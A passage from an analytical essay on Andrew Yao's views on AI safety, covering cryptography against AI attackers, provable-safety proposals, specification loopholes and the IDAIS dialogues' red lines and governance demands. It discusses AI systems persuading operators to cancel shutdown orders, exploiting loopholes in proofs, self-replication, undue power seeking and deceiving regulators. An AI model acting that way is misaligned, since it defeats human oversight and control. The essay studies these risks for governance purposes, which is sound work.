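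The attack doesn't work against ElGamal or lattice cryptography in general, and it didn't affect any system in use. The same work also sped up an attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, by a factor of 200 to 800, but that attack is still impractical.

HAWK matters to Yao's argument because people trusted it for much the same reason they trust ElGamal, which is that experts had looked for a flaw and not found one. ElGamal has a far longer record, but a record of failed attacks by people is weaker evidence once machines can search for attacks too, and do so in a weekend. Yao's boundary between what AI can and can't break is real for any scheme whose assumption is true, but nobody can say for certain which schemes those are.

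### Quantum key distribution

Yao's other example, quantum key distribution, does not depend on assuming that some problems are hard to solve. Brassard and the American physicist Charles Bennett devised it in 1984. The sender transmits single photons, each carrying a random bit in one of two encodings, picked at random. The receiver measures each photon in a randomly chosen encoding. The two then compare their choices of encoding in public, keep only the bits where the choices matched, and reveal and discard some of these bits as a test.

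An eavesdropper who measures a photon has to guess the encoding too, and a wrong guess disturbs the photon. If the eavesdropper intercepts every photon and sends on a replacement, about a quarter of the kept bits won't match. The chance that 50 test bits all match anyway is (3/4)⁵⁰, or less than one in a million.

Yao concluded that nothing in the universe could in principle break the method unless someone overturned quantum mechanics (Turing AI). For the idealised protocol, that is right. A real system depends on several further assumptions:

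- **Identity.** Each side must know that it is talking to the other. Yao said that two strangers could agree on a key over a public channel, but an impostor could sit between two complete strangers and agree on a separate key with each. To prevent this, the two sides need a short secret in advance, or digital signatures, which bring back the assumptions about hard problems.
- **Equipment.** The lasers, detectors and random number generators must behave as the proof requires. In *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination* (2010), Lars Lydersen and colleagues blinded the detectors of two commercial systems with bright light and controlled what they registered, without leaving a trace.
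- **Relays.** Optical fibre absorbs photons, so long networks pass keys through relay stations, which the users have to trust. China's network, which Yao put at more than 10,000 kilometres, needs such stations. Someone who breaks into a relay can read the keys without touching a photon.
- **Use of the key.** Perfect secrecy requires a fresh key as long as the message. If users instead feed a short key into a cipher such as AES, they rely on AES.

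Wang Xuemei (2026) reports in *Turing-Preisträger lobt Chinas Fortschritte in der Quantenkryptografie* that, at WAIC, Brassard called the infrastructure expensive but necessary. An AI system attacking such a network would probably target the relay computers or their operators rather than the photons.

Scientists designed encryption to withstand ordinary computers, and Yao concluded that, with a sound mathematical basis, they could also build systems that withstand attacks by AI. This is a reasonable hope for some parts of the control problem. For example, an operator could sign shutdown commands so that no AI system could forge an order cancelling them. But the signature would not stop the system from persuading the operator to sign one. Cryptography can protect particular channels against a hostile machine, but the guarantee Yao found lacking in 2025 concerned the machine's own behaviour.

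### Two proposals for provable safety

Provable safety is the proposal to build or run AI systems only when there is proof that they meet a written safety specification. A well-known version comes from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both American physicists by training. Their paper *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that people write the specification and a powerful AI system writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. A simple checker verifies the proof, and secure hardware blocks any program that fails. Nobody has to trust or even understand the AI that wrote the proof. Finding a proof may take superhuman ability, but one existing proof checker is only 300 lines of code.

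Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the final program to be a neural network, because language models look too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover algorithms, then extract what the networks have learned as ordinary code. Tegmark gave a toy example in a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers, used an automatic method to turn what it had learned into a Python program, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. A language model would be much harder to convert, because much of its knowledge may have no short description.

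They also argue that only a mathematical proof can guarantee control. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AGI might find it. This reasoning holds for a finite model of the computer. But a developer without a proof usually can't tell whether no proof exists or nobody has found one yet, so a missing proof is a reason for caution rather than evidence of a flaw.

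Stuart Russell also wants mathematical guarantees, as he said in *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), but his "provably beneficial AI" is a different idea. He distrusts fixed objectives because a machine with a badly written one might give its users what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. According to Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a talk at Oxford in February 2025, Russell would have the machine pursue what people want while remaining uncertain what that is.

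A calculation shows why this could make a machine accept control. Suppose it considers an action that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Letting the user decide is worth 8 on average, if the user always stops the action when it would be harmful and otherwise allows it. So the machine does better by asking and has no reason to resist being switched off.

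The result depends on the user's judgement and on the machine's uncertainty about what the user wants. In this example, the machine does better by not asking if the user judges correctly less than two-thirds of the time. If the machine becomes certain, it gains nothing by asking. The theorem is also about an idealised game, so it doesn't prove anything about a trained system. In Cheng's account, Russell suggests only that such guarantees might one day support provably beneficial AI.

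Yao knows at least the names of both ideas. On 4 July 2024, the day of the panel with Reddy, he gave a keynote on "Research Directions in AI Safety Governance" at another WAIC forum. According to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), he used "Beneficial AGI" and "Provably Safe AGI" as examples to introduce a theoretical framework for AI safety. This summary, by the Tsinghua institute that organised the forum, doesn't name Russell or Tegmark or record Yao endorsing either proposal. The website of Yao's own institute has an undated abstract of a talk by Russell about systems that are "provably safe and beneficial by design" (Tsinghua IIIS), but hosting a speaker doesn't imply endorsement. Yao did call for basic theoretical research to build safe AI in 2024, and in 2026 he said that reliable large AI systems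 would need a "mathematics for AI".

### The problem of the specification

The main objection to provable safety is that nobody can write down everything people mean by "safe", or model the world exactly enough to prove that a system will stay safe in it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

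Even without new physics, a safety proof can fail if its model leaves something out. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that read secrets from the side effects of processors guessing which instructions to run next. A program could be provably correct and still leak secrets, because the proof's model of the processor left those effects out. The problem is worse in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to refuse any order without a proof of safety, but no one has a mathematical model of the human body on which to base such a proof.

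In reply, they concede that "don't drive humanity extinct" is hard to formalise, and suggest starting with narrower requirements, such as that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. The developers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, have already proved that its code meets its specification. Yao's proposal for DNA screening would fit the same approach. One can prove that an order matches nothing on a list of dangerous sequences, though the proof gives no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

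I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

A set of narrow guarantees would rule out many of the ways a system could cause harm, but it would not guarantee that the system is safe.

### What cheaper proofs change

Proving code correct used to take an enormous amount of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that the proof for some 8,700 lines of code took about 20 person-years. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro still named writing the code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps.

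AI has since made both much easier. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI had to write the code as well as the proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but in only 27% in Lean, a language mathematicians use for computer-checked proofs.

Making proofs easier to produce does not make specifications easier to write. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line whose meaning mathematicians agree on, but "does not harm people" has no such statement. Even simple specifications can go wrong. If a programmer requires only that a sorting program return its output in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and a checker will accept the proof. An AI system that is very good at finding proofs will also be good at finding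 such loopholes.

Writing a good specification means turning a vague worry into an exact definition, and Yao doubted that AI could do this kind of work. Hu reports that in the discussion after the lecture, Yao said current large models still couldn't create concepts (创造观念) or abstract from concrete problems. He didn't expect AI to replace an Einstein in the foreseeable future. He also advised researchers to treat AI as a partner that makes mistakes, and to build mechanisms that filter those mistakes out. In mathematics, proof checkers do this.

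Yao's own lecture included evidence on the other side. He said that in May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, open for 80 years, about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had guessed that the number grows only a little faster than *n*, and the model used deep algebraic number theory to show that he was wrong.

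Yao called this real autonomy, because a person could hand over the problem and wait two days for the result. According to Turing AI's transcript, he also joked that he had begun to worry about his own job. He made the remark about abstraction soon afterwards, so by abstraction he presumably meant something that the disproof didn't require. Still, it is hard to see how a system that couldn't abstract at all could settle a problem that specialists had failed to solve for 80 years.

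The part about creating concepts is harder to judge. Erdős had posed the unit distance problem, so the disproof tested whether a model could answer a question, not whether it could come up with one. Yao's definition of a pseudorandom generator was a different sort of achievement, because the hard part was finding the right thing to define. The same would be true of a formal definition of "loss of control". If a model proposes one, people will still have to judge whether it captures what they are afraid of, because a proof checker can't check that.

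## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and Yao's case for common rules

In June 2023, Yao told the BAAI Conference that people urgently needed to agree on how to govern AI before anyone created AGI and an arms race began, according to Wallstreetcn. The article gives no reason for this deadline, but a plausible one is that a country that already had AGI would lose a great deal by accepting limits on it. No country yet knows whether it will be ahead, so each has some reason to want limits on the winner. The drawback of agreeing early is that people have to write rules for systems nobody has seen.

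Yao gave a much stronger warning at WAIC on 4 July 2024. He said people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, quotes the remark and cites the conference's opening ceremony page. The quotation reads like transcribed spoken English, so it is probably closer to Yao's words than that day's newspaper paraphrases. Unlike a year later, he didn't attribute this prediction to other experts. But he made it conditional on doing nothing, which makes it an argument for governance.

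He has said much less in public about what the rules should be. In July 2025 he spoke to Jin about where the work should happen, saying that Shanghai had the timing, location and people to attract foreign experts and become a world centre for safety governance. Specific rules appear in the documents he signed with others.

### Oxford, October 2023

Yao founded IDAIS with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, worked with Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation to organise the first meeting, which took place shortly before Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. FAR.AI Staff's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the aims as building a shared understanding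 of the risks and having some influence on talks between governments.

More than 20 scientists and governance experts met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. Only some of them signed the joint statement, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded.

The signatories wanted governments to be able to see what developers were building. In their text, reproduced in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), they recommend compulsory registration of models above a certain capability, independent audits, and monitoring of large data centres. Developers would also have to predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release, since frequent wrong predictions would show that a company didn't understand its own product.

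They also proposed red lines, which are capabilities or behaviour that no AI system may have. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to immediately shut down the system and every copy of it. A company can do this while the model runs only on its own servers. Once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone might have a copy and nobody can recall them all.

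Finally, the signatories asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund outside safety research in at least the same proportion.

The English and Chinese texts differ on a point that matters when quoting Yao. In the English, the signatories believe AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", while the Chinese uses 将 ("will") instead of "may". The Chinese makes Yao sound more confident, though the difference is smaller than it looks because a risk is already only a possibility.

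Yao's comment in the press release was mild. He wanted people to "work together as a global community" on safe progress, while Russell said that developers who couldn't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

### Beijing's red lines and the *Science* paper

The group met again in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, with BAAI as a partner, and specified the red lines. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

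- have the ability to copy or improve itself unless people expressly approve and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines

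Most of these lines concern what a system can do, whether or not it ever does so, which means an inspector can test for them in a sealed environment. Power seeking is harder to judge because a trading program gains money and an office assistant gains access to files in ordinary work, and the signatories didn't define when a system gains power "unduly". The line on deception is there to keep the tests for the other four reliable.

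To enforce the lines, the signatories proposed giving countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their AI rules met a common standard. Developers would carry the burden of proof and could meet it with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Proofs are Yao's field, but the record does not show who asked for them.

Zhang Peng of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and Li Hang of ByteDance also signed. Neither had previously expressed major concern about the risks of the most advanced AI, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by Beijing-based Concordia AI. The statement was not binding, so it did not commit their companies to anything. Later that month another signatory, BAAI's founding chairman Zhang Hongjiang, personally called for spending at least 10 or 15% of AI research money on safety, less than the third that the statement had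 demanded.

In May 2024 Yao, Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors repeated that demand in the *Science* paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which Tsinghua's school of public policy (SPPM) reprinted in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024). They estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. If publications are a fair guide to spending, raising safety's share to a third would mean a more than tenfold increase.

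The paper also addresses the problem of writing rules early by proposing policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Someone who expects AGI in three years and someone who expects it in 30 can accept the same rule, because the second person thinks it won't apply for a long time. Until such laws exist, companies would make "if-then" commitments. A developer might promise to stop training a model if it proved able to copy itself onto outside servers.

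The weak point of this approach is detecting when a model has reached the trigger. The paper acknowledges that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so it calls for large safety margins. It also calls for governments to be ready to license the most capable systems and halt their development.

### Venice, September 2024

In Venice, on 5–8 September 2024, the participants discussed the institutions that would apply such rules. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) prints the whole statement, which describes AI safety as a "global public good". Economists use the term for something that benefits every country, including those that don't pay for it, like the eradication of smallpox. Each government is tempted to let others pay, which is an argument for sharing the cost.

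The signatories proposed an international body through which national authorities would agree on model registration, incident reports and emergency plans. The developer of a system above a set level of capability would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system was safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The signatories also wanted early-warning thresholds, so that stricter checks would begin before a system reached a red line.

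The signatories' most useful addition was verification. China and the United States might each accept limits if the other did, but each would suspect the other of secretly training a forbidden model, so neither will hold back unless it can check. The signatories suggested audits, tamper-evident software records and mechanisms built into AI chips, with international funds to develop them. These methods would have to confirm what a computer was doing without exposing commercial or military secrets, a problem similar to private computation, which Yao pioneered in the 1980s.

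Futurism, an American technology site, found the Venice statement relatively vague about what the risks are and how they might arise. The criticism is fair if the statement is read alone, but its signatories referred readers to the red lines from the Beijing dialogue.

### Shanghai and London

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, focused on deception. Its signatories asserted that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", according to IDAIS. Yao signed this claim about existing systems a month after speaking about what models would do once they became intelligent enough.

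The signatories asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted red lines that countries could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the beginning. The Oxford signatories had already asked in 2023 for AI to be kept under human control and aligned with human values, so Jin was wrong to describe the result as the first global call for both.

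The London statement of April 2026, which Tsinghua University published in both languages, is the most detailed and the least concerned with AGI. Its signatories expected people or groups with minimal resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delayed release, under a legal compact and not just voluntary promises. Developers would give trusted defenders early access to let them fix weaknesses first. The signatories recognised that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, and for such models they recommended research into removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

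| Meeting | Main concern | Limits on AI systems | Money for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Uncontrolled development | Red lines, not yet specified, with immediate shutdown | At least a third of AI research budgets |
| Beijing, 2024 | Misuse and loss of control | Five red lines | At least a third |
| Venice, 2024 | Catastrophic risks that cross borders | Beijing's red lines, with early-warning thresholds | Funds growing to "a significant fraction" of AI research spending |
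| Shanghai, 2025 | Deception and loss of control | Red lines that countries can verify | No figure in IDAIS's summary |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Thresholds for testing and delayed release | No figure |

The later demands are easier for rival governments to accept. Whatever they think about AGI, neither China nor the United States wants criminals to shut down its hospitals. But the London signatories did not repeat the red lines, even though they described systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks was meant to prevent something close to this.

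Few of these proposals appear in Yao's own reported remarks. He did advocate DNA screening at Tengchong, four months before the London signatories asked governments to make it compulsory. His signature is the evidence of his views on registration, market access and the one-third share. He presumably accepts the general programme, since he helped convene the dialogues and kept signing, but a joint text doesn't show which demands he would defend alone.

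### Yao and China's counterpart to the safety institutes

CnAISDA's founders launched it in February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Some sources give June 2025 instead, which is probably the date of the Carnegie paper, published on 16 June. Singer and colleagues name Yao as one of four people involved in building the network, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute co-hosted the launch.

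The Chinese network's standing with the government is less clear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and an IDAIS signatory, wrote that it had government support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but couldn't establish the exact relationship. In mid-2025 they saw no sign of dedicated staff or a budget, and the listed address was at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Some members of the Chinese network test models, but the network mainly represents China abroad.

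Singer and colleagues suggested that its official backer might be the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. On 26 July 2025 the head of one of the commission's centres spoke at a CnAISDA session at WAIC, which Yao attended, according to Wang Miao's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), a report for the technology site IT Home. The speech is consistent with the suggestion but does not confirm it.

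### Objections from Dong Ting and Gong Ke

Dong Ting, also writing from Tsinghua, doubts that such warnings can unite governments. In Dong's view, countries and companies define AI risk to suit themselves, then present the definition as science. Dong argues that American talk of existential risk from frontier models portrays Silicon Valley as both the source of the danger and the indispensable partner in controlling it, and that European talk of ethics favours Europe's regulators. Dong's example from China is the claim that AI safety is a global public good, the central idea of the Venice statement.

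That example supports Dong less than it appears to, because scientists from several Western countries had signed a statement containing the same phrase in Oxford, so it wasn't simply a Chinese position. People with a stake in an issue can also be right about it. Dong accepts that technical safeguards remain essential, and recommends that countries try different forms of governance and learn from one another. The Venice signatories allowed for such differences by asking countries to recognise each other's safety frameworks.

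Learning by experiment works when countries can recover from their mistakes. If one country's lax rules let a developer publish a model that helps people make a pandemic virus, its neighbours can't protect themselves with better rules of their own. For that narrow class of risks, the case for common minimum rules is strong.

Gong Ke objected in an interview with Caixin that failing to develop AI is the greatest danger. Many governments seem to share his priorities. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before a 2026 UN session on AI, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

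Most of what Yao has signed is compatible with continued AI development. The London signatories say that delays needn't be permanent, and the *Science* paper proposes sparing small, predictable models from bureaucracy. Gong's point applies more strongly to the Venice signatories' long-term aim of preventing models that could cause a global catastrophe, and to the letter on superintelligence that Yao signed in 2025.

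Another alternative to slowing down is to make developers pay for the harm they cause. The *Science* paper supports liability too, but only alongside safety cases and other rules. Suppose a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. It can pay at most a tenth before going bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Liability therefore does little to deter the catastrophes Yao fears most, though it works for harms that a court can trace and a company can afford.

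### Which demands have found takers

Governments and companies have adopted weaker versions of several demands, but the link to IDAIS is usually weak. In May 2024, two months after Zhang Peng signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to set risk thresholds and act when a model reached them. Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI joined later. Lee had met the IDAIS scientists during their Beijing visit, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The meetings may have helped, but executives willing to talk to safety scientists were probably already more willing to sign.

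Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, later signed domestic commitments, which Singer and colleagues connect to the international commitments made in Seoul. A broader framework followed on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, which was too soon for the dialogue's statement to have produced it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify regulators of the largest general-purpose models, which resembles registration, but its drafting began years before IDAIS. No government or leading developer appears to have adopted the one-third share. Governments have not agreed on binding red lines either. A wider campaign, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked them to do so by the end of 2026.

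The clearest trace of IDAIS is in a document that CnAISDA presented at its launch. Like the Venice statement, the document calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early-warning thresholds. The Chinese texts also share the phrase 进一步建立科学共识 ("further build scientific consensus"). But the document leaves out compulsory safety cases and the spending target. Yao, Fu and others were involved in both, so the shared wording mostly shows the same people bringing their ideas into a body with some official support.

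Influence on China's leaders is harder to establish. According to the organisers, officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines in 2024. In July 2026, according to MIRI, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems. This was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI, but DigiChina doubts that it shows concern about alignment as AI safety researchers use the term.

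The emergency measures resemble the Venice proposals, but Chinese law has used similar language for floods and epidemics since at least 2007. Such warnings could also reach the leadership by routes other than IDAIS. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng Nanning was the expert who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. He had signed none of the IDAIS statements published by then. Three months later, he warned at WAIC that AI could escape control by improving itself.
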